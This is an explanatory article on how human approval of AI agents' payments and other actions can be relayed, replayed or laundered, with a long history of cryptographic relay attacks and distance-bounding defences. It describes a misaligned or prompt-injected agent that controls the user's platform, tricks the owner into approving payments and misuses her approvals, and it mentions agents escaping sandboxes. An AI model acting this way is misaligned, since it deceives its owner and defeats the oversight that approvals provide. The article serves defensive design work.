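# Relay attacks on human approval of AI agents' actions

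## What is an approval step, and how could an approval be misused?

An approval step is a point where software holds an AI agent's action until a person, the approver, agrees to it. Developers put these steps before actions where a mistake would cost money or destroy something, such as a payment, a deletion, or a message to an outsider. The approval is a message (a click, a code, a signature) from the person to the system that carries out the action, and it usually travels through the same computer the agent runs on. Whoever controls that path may be able to deliver the message to the wrong place, keep it and send it again, or attach it to a different action. Cryptographers call delivering a genuine answer to the wrong place a relay attack, and they have studied such attacks for decades in devices such as car keys and payment cards. How these attacks apply to AI agents is a newer question,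 and much of the published work on it dates from 2026.

### Agents and tool calls

Researchers disagree on what makes a system an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a goal that takes several steps, use tools to change things instead of only conversing, and cope with loosely worded instructions. In practice, that meant making at least three tool calls in a row without help and having write access to a computer.

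A tool is functionality that a developer offers to a language model, such as looking up the weather or issuing a refund. A tool call is model output that names one of those tools and fills in its input values. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps: the application sends the model a request and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs the corresponding code, the application sends back the result, and the model gives a final answer or makes further calls. The model only proposes a call, which ordinary software then executes, and an approval step fits between the two.

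Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to pay a 100-euro invoice from a printing firm. The agent has a payment tool and can read her email, where the invoice arrived. It finds the invoice and produces a tool call that amounts to "pay the printing firm 100 euros, with this invoice number as the reference", but no money has moved yet.

### From request to execution

Between that tool call and the payment lie five stages: request, display, answer, check and execution.

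The request begins when the software recognises that a call needs approval and holds it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a toolkit in which the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, then returns the pending call with a saved state. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a design guide from Amazon's cloud business, describes a product that pauses the agent and passes the function's name and values to the application, which shows them to the user as a yes-or-no question. The shop owner reads something like "Pay 100 euros to the printing firm?" and answers. A sample expense workflow from Cloudflare, a company that hosts web services, waits up to seven days for an answer, records who approved, and only then processes the expense.

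In the check, a stage users never see, a program must confirm that a valid approval exists for this payment before execution, when the money is sent. The program may run at the service (the system that carries out the action), which in this example is the bank. It may also run much closer to the agent. In OpenAI's toolkit, for example, the application marks the pending call as approved and resumes the same run.

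An earlier check determines whether the person is asked at all. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes the loop for coding agents as "model proposes, harness checks, human approves, tool executes". The harness is the software wrapped around the model, and it compares each call with a list of rules. If a rule already allows the call, the person isn't asked. Such rules often exist because a person once clicked "always allow". The shop owner might grant standing approval for payments to the printing firm, which saves her from approving each one but means she judges them all in advance, on the day she grants it. AWS advises developers to limit each standing approval to a specific command, set of values or resource, to keep it revocable, and never to issue one that covers every future operation of a type.

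CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, the agencies want human approval for actions that are high in impact or hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. CyberScoop reports that they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions qualify. AWS similarly wants fixed rules to determine the final risk level of a request, because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be tricked into classifying a dangerous request as harmless. It puts payments in the tier that needs stricter approval.

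Agents differ in when they ask for approval. Staufer and colleagues found that command-line agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents ask only at risky moments such as logins and payments. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at checkout. At the end of 2025, they documented that Perplexity's browser agent Comet acted without asking once the user had given it a task.

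*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, by Wang, Li and Tian (2026; a different Wang from the one who wrote on laundering), surveyed 21 widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise platforms as of April 2026. It found that 15 of them (71 per cent) ship at least one mechanism through which users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the material, and one coded the rest with spot checks from the other. They used public documents, so they would have missed undisclosed mechanisms. *Approve What, Exactly?*, by Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), cites the survey when it writes that 15 of 21 production agent systems "rely on" some form of approval at run time. That wording is a little stronger than the data, since the survey records whether a mechanism exists, not whether it is on by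 default or how often it is triggered. The 21 prominent products are also not a random sample of agents, but the figure does support the modest claim that asking a person is a standard safeguard in leading products.

### Who someone is, and what they agreed to

Most of the technology that people associate with approval was built for logging in. A password, a fingerprint or a six-digit code is evidence of who is there, but an approval has to be evidence that this person agreed to pay this firm this amount on this occasion.

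An approval can show that a person took part without showing which action she approved. Suppose the bank emails the shop owner a one-time code and receives the correct code back. This is evidence that someone with access to her email took part. But the code doesn't specify the printing firm or the 100 euros, and it would have looked just as valid with any other payment. Kodathala and colleagues make this point about one-time codes in general. They propose that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who has taken over the agent still cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that the system then executes. Security engineers call the second condition binding, which means tying an approval to an exact action and context so that it is invalid for any other.

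*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal from the service's side. The bank receives a message and has to determine whether the human was responsible for it, meaning that the human saw the message and approved it. Seeing it matters as much as approving it. If the shop owner presses yes beneath a text that differs from what the bank receives, she has not agreed to the bank's version, even though she did press yes. Even when an approval is perfectly bound to the message, a person can still approve a harmful payment that the screen displays truthfully. How closely people read such requests is a separate question.

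### Why the agent may work against its owner

A loosely bound approval matters mainly because the agent may not do what its owner wants. Breckenridge and colleagues give two reasons this could happen. One is misalignment, in which training has left the agent pursuing a different goal from its owner's, with no outsider involved. The other is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. A language model receives its orders and its data as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction from its owner. In the example, the planted instruction could be in the message that carries the invoice. CyberScoop notes that some companies have admitted that prompt injection may never be solved. Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt-injection weaknesses in two of the five browser agents in their index.

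Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the hijacked agent controls the whole platform, meaning the computer and software the person is using, and that everything the person sends to the service passes through it. They assume the service itself is honest. In the invoice example, the agent can therefore determine both what the shop owner reads and what reaches the bank. They concede that this is a strong assumption, but defend it on the grounds that companies are building agents ever deeper into ordinary computers and that agents have already escaped the restricted environments meant to contain them. An approval step that holds against a much weaker agent, such as one that can only write in a chat window, may fail against one that controls the platform. Any claim that an approval is "secure" should therefore state how much the agent is assumed to control.

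Even without an attacker, software can execute something other than what a person approved. Wang found such cases while assuming an honest model, a benign task and no planted text.

### Relay, replay and laundering

In a relay, someone passes messages between two honest parties so that one party's genuine answer counts in the wrong place. The shop owner, believing that she is answering the question about her invoice, gives a real and fresh answer, and the bank accepts that answer in an exchange she knows nothing about. Nobody forges anything. Both she and the bank follow their procedures correctly, and each is mistaken about whom or what the other is dealing with. (Cryptographers illustrate this with the chess grandmaster problem, in which a novice holds his own against two masters by carrying each one's moves to the other.)

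A replay reuses a genuine approval. Suppose the owner approved only one payment of 100 euros to the printing firm on Monday, but on Tuesday the bank accepts the same approval again and pays the firm another 100 euros. Kodathala and colleagues call an approval replayable if one response can cause two executions, or an execution in another session. Every detail of the second payment may match what she saw, so comparing the payment with the approval will not catch the replay.

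Laundering makes an approval count for something it didn't cover, or makes approval from someone without authority count as valid. For example, a shop owner approves a payment of 100 euros to a printing firm, and the system uses that approval to pay 1,000 euros or to pay someone else. Or a shop assistant, or the printing firm itself, approves the payment, and the system treats the approval as the owner's. Kodathala and colleagues retell a case of this second kind from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which Shapira and colleagues probed agents for weaknesses. An agent double-checked before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had asked for the reset, who was not the owner.

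The word comes from Wang, who uses it more narrowly, for a mismatch between the approved action and the executed one, and gives it a formal definition. Let $G$ be what the person granted and $c$ a later tool call. $D_G(c)$ is true if the grant covers the call. $E(c,\sigma)$ is everything that happens when the call runs while the computer is in state $\sigma$, and $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$ is the set of effects that the grant permits. Laundering occurs when the software runs $c$ without asking again and

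$$\neg D_G(c) \quad \text{or} \quad E(c,\sigma) \not\subseteq \mathrm{Perm}_G(c).$$

The left-hand condition describes a call outside the grant, such as a payment to a firm that the owner never approved. The right-hand condition describes exactly the call she approved, but carrying it out does something more than her approval allowed, as if paying the invoice also started a monthly subscription. Wang measures both against a written policy about what a given approval covers, rather than what the approver had in mind. This makes the definition testable but leaves open whether the policy matches what people think they are agreeing to.

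The categories overlap. If a relay takes the owner's answer to one question and uses it to approve a payment of 1,000 euros, it is also laundering. The terms are still worth separating because a defence against one may not stop the others. Relay refers to the route an answer takes, replay to its reuse, and laundering to a change in what it stands for.

### Nonces, digests and signatures

The standard defences combine challenge and response with nonces and digital signatures. The service sends a challenge that only the right device can answer. The challenge contains a nonce, a number used only once, so a recorded answer to one challenge does not work for another. The device answers with a digital signature, which it computes from the message and a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but nobody can use that key or old signatures to make a new one.

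A digest ties the signature to the invoice. It is a short fingerprint of data, which a fixed public procedure computes, and it changes if the data change: 101 euros in place of 100 gives an unrelated result. Since "100" and "100.00" would also give different digests, Kodathala and colleagues first put every request into one standard form. Write $H$ for the digest procedure, $n$ for the nonce and $k$ for the private key. In outline, the owner's device produces

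$$h = H(\text{payee, amount, reference}), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(n, h).$$

Before paying, the bank recomputes $h$ from the payment it is about to make, checks that it issued $n$ and has not already accepted an answer to it, and verifies $s$. Kodathala and colleagues built a design that puts the digest in the challenge, so an ordinary passkey (a sign-in key stored on a phone) signs the payment along with the nonce. Each approval also expires and can cause at most one execution.

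As they acknowledge, that design has a weakness. The passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so the owner still depends on whatever page describes the payment to her. Many systems also leave out the digest. A signature over the nonce alone is good evidence that the owner's device responded a moment ago, but it doesn't show which question she had in front of her. Nobody can forge that signature, but it is still valid if someone relays it elsewhere.

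## Why can a proof of identity that cannot be forged still be relayed?

Stronger signatures and better-protected keys make messages harder to forge, but they don't prevent a relay attack, because the attacker only passes along genuine messages. The standard example is a chess trick that predates the security research by about a decade.

### The chess grandmaster problem

In 1976 the mathematician John Conway described how someone who can barely play chess could score a point against two grandmasters. *Hypergames and full completeness for system F (rough draft)* (2008) retells the story with a little girl, Anna-Louise, who plays the world champions Boris Spassky and Bobby Fischer at the same time, taking black against Spassky and white against Fischer.

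She starts at the board where she has Black, because at the other she would need an opening move of her own. Spassky has White, so she waits for him to move. Suppose he advances his king's pawn two squares. She opens with the same move against Fischer. Fischer replies by advancing a queenside pawn, and she plays that move against Spassky. Spassky then brings out a knight, and she brings out the same knight against Fischer.

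Both boards now show the same game and will until the end. In effect, Spassky is playing White against Fischer. If either man wins, Anna-Louise has lost to him and beaten the other. If they draw, she has drawn with both. She scores one point out of two in every case. According to *Information, Processes and Games* (2016), two players conspired to try this on the grandmaster Alexander Alekhine in the 1920s.

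An arbiter who checked either board would find only legal moves. Fischer would be right to conclude that he was up against world-class play, but mistaken to credit it to the girl. Boureanu and Vaudenay, in *Challenges in Distance-Bounding*, call her strategy a typical relay attack.

### A card that proves who you are

The identification schemes of the 1980s allowed the same mistake. In *How To Prove Yourself*, Fiat and Shamir (1987) sought a smart card that its owner could safely show to somebody hostile, such as a foreign government that photocopies passports. They wanted Alice (the prover) to be able to prove to Bob (the verifier) that she is Alice, without Bob being able to prove to anyone else that he is Alice, however many of her proofs he had watched.

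Their scheme uses arithmetic modulo $n$, which keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. If $n$ is the product of two large secret primes, finding square roots modulo $n$ is impractical for anyone who doesn't know the primes. The card's issuer knows them. It derives a public number $m$ from Alice's details and stores a secret square root $s$ on her card, so that $s^2 = m$ modulo $n$. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio (1987), in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, give the simplest version, in which each round has four steps:

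1. The card picks a random number $r$ and sends $t = r^2 \bmod n$.
2. The verifier sends back a random bit $e$, which is 0 or 1.
3. The card answers with $a = r s^e \bmod n$, which is $r$ if the bit was 0 and $rs$ if it was 1.
4. The verifier checks that $a^2 = t m^e \bmod n$.

As a small example, let $n = 77$ and $s = 5$, so $m = 25$. The card picks 9 and sends 4, the remainder when $9^2 = 81$ is divided by 77. The verifier sends 1, and the card answers $9 \times 5 = 45$. Both $45^2$ and $4 \times 25$ leave remainder 23 when divided by 77, so the verifier accepts.

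An impostor without $s$ can prepare for a 0 or a 1 but not both, because anyone who had both answers to the same $t$ could divide one by the other to get $s$ (here, 45 divided by 9 is 5). The impostor passes each round with probability one half, and all twenty rounds with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Fiat and Shamir judged that nobody would present a forged passport at those odds. For national security they suggested $2^{-30}$, at which an impostor who tried a thousand times a day would succeed on average once every 3,000 years.

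The verifier also gains nothing he could use later. The fresh random $r$ masks the secret in every answer, and he could have written an equally convincing transcript himself by choosing $e$ and $a$ first and working out $t$ from them. A proof like this, which convinces the verifier without revealing anything about the secret, is called a zero-knowledge proof. Because the card uses each $r$ only once, a recorded answer is useful only if the next verifier happens to ask the same question.

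In February 1987 the *New York Times* quoted Shamir on what this meant for credit cards. "I can go to a Mafia-owned store a million successive times", he said, and the owners still could not impersonate him.

### The restaurant and the jeweller

Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio took up the remark and described an attack they named the mafia fraud. Alice is about to pay at a mafia-owned restaurant. Across town, a member of the mafia has picked out a diamond at an honest jeweller's. A secret radio link connects the restaurant's card terminal to the mafia member's fake card.

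Alice's card sends 4 to the restaurant's terminal, which radios it to the fake card, and the fake card presents it to the jeweller. The jeweller's terminal replies with a 1, which the gang relays back to Alice's card. Her card answers 45, the fake card passes that on, and the jeweller's check succeeds. After twenty rounds, the jeweller has excellent evidence that Alice's card is answering him. The card really is answering, but from the restaurant across town. The gang does all this without learning that the secret is 5.

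The fraud works only if the gang can make the two identity checks happen at the same time. Desmedt and colleagues concede that this will not always be possible, though it becomes easier if Alice eats at the restaurant often. *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) adds that Alice's answers are useless once she has finished paying. Shamir was therefore right about what the owners could do after she left, but wrong about what they could do while she was there.

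None of this contradicts Fiat and Shamir's mathematics. Their one-in-a-million bound covers an impostor who does not know the secret and cannot compute the square roots the answers require. The man at the jeweller's does not know the secret, but he is connected to a card that computes the roots for him. Bengio and colleagues say that the scheme needs more careful implementation but is not fatally flawed.

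Checking the customer's appearance might have prevented the fraud. Fiat and Shamir's cards can carry a physical description of the holder, and Desmedt and colleagues say the fraud works only against systems that omit the description or check it badly. They add that if descriptions were unique and every verifier checked them perfectly, the whole exchange would be unnecessary, because the card could reveal its secret openly and nobody else could use it. An online service has no customer physically present, so it has to rely on the messages it receives.

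### Genuine messages defeat the usual defences

Encrypting every message would not stop the attack. A relay need not read what it carries, as Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues point out in *Security of Distance-Bounding* (2017), a survey of the field. Even if Alice's card encrypts its answers specifically for the restaurant, the restaurant can decrypt them and its accomplice can encrypt them again for the jeweller.

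Signatures, nonces and zero-knowledge proofs all work as designed here, but they prevent things the gang doesn't need to do. A signature would let the jeweller detect an altered or invented answer, but the gang passes on the real one unchanged. A nonce would let him reject an old answer, but Alice's card has produced this one within the last second or so, in response to his own challenge. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the secret inside the card, but the gang can relay the card's answers without knowing the secret.

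Many people suggested making identification mutual, so that Alice would also know whom she was dealing with. Bengio and colleagues reject this too, because the conspirators can forward the extra challenges and answers in the same way. The restaurant might not even have to lie about its identity, since Alice already knows she is eating there.

Researchers differ on which attacks count as mafia fraud. In their survey, Avoine and colleagues treat the middleman as passive, unlike the usual man-in-the-middle, who changes messages and whom ordinary cryptography can stop. The earlier *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2011), on the radio chips in contactless cards, also includes attackers who withhold or insert messages. *Security evaluation of quantum distance-bounding protocols via semidefinite programming* (2026) lets attackers delay,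 drop and modify messages as well as relay them. A designer has to plan for all of these attacks, but relaying messages unchanged is enough to defeat the Fiat-Shamir card.

A standard definition of secure authentication also permits plain copying. In *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) imagine an adversary who controls the whole network and can read, change, delay and replay any message, or start new sessions at will. They call a protocol secure if such an adversary can get a party to accept only by relaying messages faithfully. They argue that an adversary who does that "has functioned just like a wire". They mention the mafia fraud and say that it is damaging in some settings but is not an attack in theirs.

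The difference is whether the parties intend to communicate with each other. In Bellare and Rogaway's model, each party starts with the name of its intended partner. If two computers are each other's intended partners, it doesn't matter who carries their messages, but Alice never intended to communicate with the jeweller. A proof that a protocol meets this kind of definition is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a relay can do harm when people use the protocol.

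### When the prover is in on it

Alice is a victim in the restaurant, but Desmedt and colleagues noted in a single line that a similar fraud is possible if she is willing to help. Bengio and colleagues worked out the details. Alice wants to get a man into a country under her identity. At the border, the officer's terminal sends questions to the man's fake card, which radios them to Alice, and she sends back the right answers. The researchers named this the terrorist fraud because the consequences could be disastrous if the traveller were a terrorist.

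In a mafia fraud, the prover and the verifier are both honest and neither knows about the relay, whereas in a terrorist fraud the prover takes part in it. The verifier can receive identical messages in both cases, so the border officer could not tell from the messages whether Alice was a dupe or an accomplice.

She could also give the man her secret, but researchers don't count that as terrorist fraud. By Avoine and colleagues' definition, the prover helps as much as she can without giving the attacker any advantage in future attacks. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026) keeps this distinction, placing terrorist fraud between mafia fraud and disclosure of the key. A prover has good reason not to disclose her secret. Desmedt and colleagues imagine Alice renting hers out to a traveller, which earns her money and an alibi. They compare this to Russian roulette because the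 traveller could commit a crime as Alice. Sometimes the prover cannot hand over what identifies her. Someone under home confinement cannot take off an electronic ankle bracelet, but might get an accomplice to stay near the monitoring equipment and relay its signals.

A protocol could use this reluctance as a defence by making anyone who gives useful help also give away the key. The Fiat-Shamir card partly has this property. If Alice gave the traveller both possible answers in advance, he could divide one by the other to obtain her secret, so she has to stay in contact and answer only the question the officer asks. This rules out help prepared in advance but not a live relay. Boureanu and Vaudenay report that some researchers consider it dangerous to build a protocol that can ever leak its key, but argue that a security proof can establish that honest provers run no risk.

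An AI agent that tricks the shop owner into answering the bank's challenge commits something close to mafia fraud, since she and the bank are both honest. An approver who knowingly lets an agent answer in her place is closer to the prover in terrorist fraud, even if she means no harm.

### Fixed response times

The cryptography is not at fault, so the early remedies were physical. Bengio and colleagues proposed that the verifier shut the card in a metal box that blocks radio signals until the exchange is over. A dishonest restaurant could use a box that lets signals through, but it would gain nothing, because the accomplice's card would be sealed inside the jeweller's box. The same method would stop the traveller at the border from consulting Alice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that other signals, such as ultrasound, might still get out. There is no equivalent of the box for an approval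 that has to cross the internet.

Desmedt also suggested that the prover sign its own location. In 1990 Thomas Beth and Desmedt proposed using time. In chess terms, every player must reply after exactly the same interval, such as three minutes. Spassky moves at noon and expects an answer at 12:03. If Anna-Louise takes ten seconds to carry his move to Fischer, Fischer replies at 12:03:10. She needs another ten seconds to return with his reply, so she is twenty seconds late. To answer on time, she would have to choose the move herself, which requires knowing how to play chess.

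If the honest reply takes a fixed time $T$ and the relay adds a delay $\delta$ in each direction, the answer arrives after $T + 2\delta$. This exposes the relay only if the verifier's clock is precise enough to register $2\delta$ and the honest prover's response time varies by less than that. The relay must also take some time, which the speed of light guarantees over any distance, although the delay may be tiny. Finally, the prover must never answer early, because an answer sent twenty seconds early would hide the delay completely.

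That last assumption is much stronger when the prover is dishonest. Bengio and colleagues credit Beth and Desmedt with solutions to the terrorist fraud as well as the mafia fraud, but timing protects against a dishonest prover only if she cannot tamper with her own device, since speeding it up could leave time for the relay.

Steady response times are also hard to achieve. In their survey, Avoine and colleagues consider a card that takes 100 milliseconds to compute an answer, with a variation of 0.1 per cent, or a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a relay to a card 15 kilometres away could go unnoticed. (They put the error at 30,000 kilometres, apparently a slip for metres.) Later distance-bounding protocols avoid this problem by timing very short exchanges that need almost no computation.

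Even with a perfect clock, the jeweller could confirm only that Alice's card was close by. Her answer of 45 depends on her secret, a random number and the jeweller's random bit, but not on what she is buying. Fiat and Shamir described a variant in which the card mixes a particular message into its first step, so that the verifier can check the message too. If the card had mixed in the restaurant's bill, the jeweller's check would have failed. This protection depends on the card receiving the true bill and not a description of the diamond.

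Without such a link, a valid answer shows that the right party answered, but not for whom or for what. If the shop owner's device signs only a nonce, the bank has the same problem as the jeweller.

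## How does distance bounding detect a relay, and how well does it work?

Distance bounding times a device's answers to set an upper limit on how far away the device is. Beth and Desmedt's version was imprecise because it also timed the card's cryptographic calculations. In 1993 Stefan Brands and David Chaum moved those calculations out of the timed part, leaving only one-bit questions that a simple circuit can answer almost at once.

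### From time to distance

The jeweller's terminal starts a clock when it sends a question and stops it when the answer arrives. The measured time $t_m$ is made up of two journeys, each lasting $t_p$, and the time $t_d$ that the card needs to process the question:

$$t_m = 2t_p + t_d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_p = \frac{t_m - t_d}{2}.$$

Nothing travels faster than light, so the distance $d$ is at most the speed of light $c$ multiplied by the time of one journey:

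$$d \le c \cdot \frac{t_m - t_d}{2}.$$

Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. If the answer arrives after 120 nanoseconds and the card uses 20 of them for processing, the round trip takes 100, so the card is at most 15 metres away. A relay that waits for the card's answer can only raise this limit, because its equipment and longer route both add time.

The clock has to be extremely accurate. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by half that, or 150 metres. An error of a millisecond changes it by 150 kilometres. Errors in $t_d$ have the same effect. If the terminal allows the card more processing time than it uses, a relay can use the extra time to carry the signal farther. A cautious designer can set $t_d$ to zero, which makes every card look a little farther away than it is but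 keeps the limit valid.

Only the terminal needs a precise clock. Avoine and colleagues contrast this with one-way timing, where the prover reports when the question arrived, so a dishonest prover can report an earlier time. The signal must travel at close to the speed of light. If the terminal timed ultrasound, attackers could relay the messages by radio, which is much faster, and avoid detection.

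Ordinary contactless cards are poorly suited to distance bounding. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, calculate that the cards' radio channel is too narrow to resolve distances more finely than about a kilometre. They also argue that payment software cannot make up for this, because the radio processing layers beneath it blur a message's arrival time before the software receives it. They recommend ultra-wideband radio, whose very short pulses can resolve distances down to centimetres.

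### The Brands-Chaum protocol

In the version that also guards against a dishonest prover, Alice's card and the jeweller's terminal go through four steps:

1. **Commitment.** The card picks a random string of $n$ bits, $M_1 \ldots M_n$, and sends a commitment to it, such as a digest of the string together with some extra random data. The commitment hides the string for now and prevents the card from changing it later.
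2. **Rapid exchange.** The terminal sends a random bit $C_i$ and starts its clock. The card immediately replies with $R_i = C_i \oplus M_i$, which is $M_i$ itself if the challenge was 0 and the opposite bit if it was 1. They do this $n$ times.
3. **Opening and signature.** The card reveals $M$ and the extra data, and signs the challenges it received together with the answers it gave.
4. **Check.** The terminal compares $M$ with the commitment, the answers with $M$, the signed bits with its own record, and the round-trip times with the limit.

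Suppose $n = 4$ and the card has picked 1011. The terminal sends 0110 one bit at a time, and the card answers 1101. Later the card opens its commitment and signs both strings, and all the values match.

When the gang is between the jeweller and Alice's card, its man at the jeweller's has to answer each bit before he could hear from the card. If he guesses, he is right half the time. His accomplices can instead question the card beforehand with challenges they make up. Each reply reveals a bit of $M$, which lets him answer the jeweller correctly and on time, but the card signs the challenges it received. If the gang sent 0100 and the card answered 1111, the signature covers those two strings and won't match if the jeweller sent 0110. This method works only if the gang predicts every one of the jeweller's bits, and it again has an even chance with each.

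The final signature therefore identifies the card and shows that it answered these particular challenges, and the timing shows that the answers could not have come from far away.

### The chance of guessing through

Relay attackers have a $(1/2)^n$ chance of passing $n$ rounds of the Brands-Chaum protocol by guessing. With 32 rounds, that is about one in 4.3 billion.

Hancke and Kuhn designed a protocol simple enough to run on a small card that has no battery and can't make signatures. The card and the terminal share a secret key. Before the timed rounds begin, the terminal sends a nonce, and both sides use it with the key to compute two strings of $n$ secret bits. In round $i$ the terminal sends a challenge of 0 or 1. The card replies with the $i$th bit of the first string if the challenge is 0, or of the second string if it is 1. It then destroys the other string's $i$th bit, so nobody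 can collect both strings from the card.

This design has no closing signature, and that helps the gang. If they question the card in advance, they guess the challenge correctly half the time and hold the right answer. The other half of the time they hold the wrong bit, but they can still send a random one, which is right half the time. Their chance in each round is

$$\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac12 = \frac34.$$

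Over 32 rounds, $(3/4)^{32}$ is about one in 10,000, so the gang is more than 400,000 times as likely to succeed against this protocol as against Brands-Chaum. Running 78 rounds instead of 32 makes up the difference. Because each round lasts a tiny fraction of a second, the simpler protocol can still be a sensible choice. Avoine and colleagues also list later designs that keep the advance computation and bring the gang's chance close to $(1/2)^n$.

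Noise makes these figures worse. Radio links sometimes corrupt a bit, and a terminal that rejected every imperfect run would annoy honest customers. If it allowed one wrong answer in 32 under Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the gang's chance of success would rise to about one in 850. Offsetting that increase requires more rounds.

### Provers who lie about their distance

In the mafia fraud, Alice's card is honest. Brands and Chaum also considered distance fraud, in which a prover cheats without any help by making herself appear closer than she is. Avoine and colleagues mention that someone might have a reason to try this with systems that track people or valuable goods, or with content providers that serve customers only in certain places.

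A distant cheat has to send her answers before the challenges reach her. In the Brands-Chaum protocol she must commit to the string $M$ beforehand, so she has to guess each challenge, again with an even chance of being right. Without the commitment she could send random answers early, wait for the challenges, and then choose the $M$ that made her answers correct. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol she knows both secret strings. Where they contain the same bit she can answer early with no risk, and elsewhere she guesses, so her chance in each round is three quarters, the same as the gang's.

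In distance hijacking, an attack discovered later, a dishonest prover exploits an honest person who really is near the verifier. The honest person's device completes the timed rounds, and the dishonest prover passes them off as his own. Avoine and colleagues report that the original Brands-Chaum protocol doesn't withstand this attack. It doesn't properly link the timed rounds to the prover's identity, so one person can answer quickly from nearby while another supplies a valid key. Defences designed for terrorist fraud don't carry over, because they rely on the dishonest prover having to share secrets with an accomplice. In distance hijacking, he shares no secrets, and the honest person doesn't know about the attack.

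Neither version of Brands-Chaum prevents terrorist fraud. Hancke and Kuhn simply assume that the prover has no accomplice closer to the verifier.

### What a security proof covers

The probabilities above are for the best known attacks on each design. For a long time, researchers had little beyond such estimates. Avoine and colleagues write that designers usually adapted known attacks to their own protocol and calculated the odds of success, and that others later found flaws in several designs analysed this way. Their own comparison of twelve protocols also covers only specified attacks and does not prove that no better attack exists.

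Proving a distance-bounding protocol secure is harder than proving ordinary authentication secure, because the mathematical model has to include travel time. One group of researchers rules out certain flows of messages during the timed rounds. Another models many provers and verifiers running at once, so its definitions also cover attacks such as hijacking. Avoine and colleagues found no formal comparison between the two approaches. They also found little agreement on how to define resistance to terrorist fraud, so a protocol can satisfy one published definition and fail another.

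Many protocols compute their secret bits with a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Researchers showed that assuming the function is pseudorandom is not enough to support the security that many designs claimed. One reason is that in distance fraud the attacker is the prover, who has the key.

Most of these proofs also assume that a bit arrives at a single instant. A real bit is a signal that lasts for a while, and a receiver usually waits until partway through to decide whether it is a 0 or a 1. An attacker with better equipment can decide sooner and use the time saved to hide the relay's delay. Very short signals and careful electronics protect against this, but a proof about the messages alone doesn't cover them.

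Distance bounding also assumes that the verifier is honest. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol lets the terminal check that the card is near, but gives it no way to prove this to anyone else. This is a serious gap in payments, because the bank has to trust the terminal's report of the timing. Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues write in *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments* that dishonest terminals break these protocols "trivially". They propose adding a tamper-resistant chip to the terminal so that the measurement no longer depends on the shopkeeper.

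### Bank cards in 2007

In *Keep Your Enemies Close* (2007), Drimer and Murdoch staged the restaurant and jeweller attack with real British bank cards. They tested it on a live shop terminal, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder, and the payment went through. A BBC consumer programme broadcast a demonstration in February 2007.

The system barely checked how long replies took. With one of the handheld readers that customers use for online banking, the relay still worked reliably after the researchers added three seconds of delay. They point out that in that time, light could travel to a card 450,000 kilometres away, farther than the Moon, and back.

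They then built a defence based on Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, adapted from radio to the electrical contacts of a chip card. It used 64 rounds, so an attacker who guessed the responses would have about a one in 100 million chance of success, and the rapid exchange took less than 50 microseconds. They calculated that an attacker with ideal equipment who used every technique they knew would have to be within about six metres. The prototype's "card" and "terminal" were on a single chip, joined by wires of up to two metres, so the result is better evidence for the timing design than for how mass-produced cards would behave. The prototype did show that the defence needs little extra circuitry.

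In *Distance bounding against smartcard relay attacks*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Drimer and Murdoch predicted that the risk from relays would be "negligible" if the banks adopted the extension. In their paper, they were less hopeful that the banks would adopt it. The UK payments association knew of no real relay fraud at that time, and Drimer and Murdoch thought criminals had easier methods. Under British practice, the customer was also liable for a fraudulent payment made with the correct PIN, so a bank could let a terminal fall back to the old, unprotected procedure knowing that its customer would bear the loss.

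### Keyless cars in 2011

A keyless car unlocks when its key is nearby, even in the driver's pocket. In 2011 Francillon, Danev and Capkun tested relays against ten keyless systems from eight manufacturers, including an add-on kit that they examined in the laboratory (*Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*). Relays worked against all ten systems, and the researchers opened and started cars with the key up to 50 metres away and out of sight.

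They traced the problem to the mistaken inference that if the car can communicate with the right key, the key is close. This inference is reasonable only when nobody is extending the signal.

Their measurements also explain why the manufacturers couldn't fix this by setting a stricter time limit on the existing keys. The cars tolerated extra delays of between 35 microseconds and tens of milliseconds, which Francillon and colleagues equate with relays of 10 to 3,000 kilometres in theory, apparently without halving for the return trip. The gap between a key's fastest and slowest response ranged from 11 to 436 microseconds, depending on the model. A 30-metre relay added only about 0.12 microseconds in one direction, too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation of even the steadiest key. Most manufacturers seem to have set their limits at 20 to 50 times their keys' variation, probably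 so that a slow response would never lock an owner out. Francillon and colleagues concluded that cars needed true distance bounding on purpose-built hardware.

### Relay protection in the card standards

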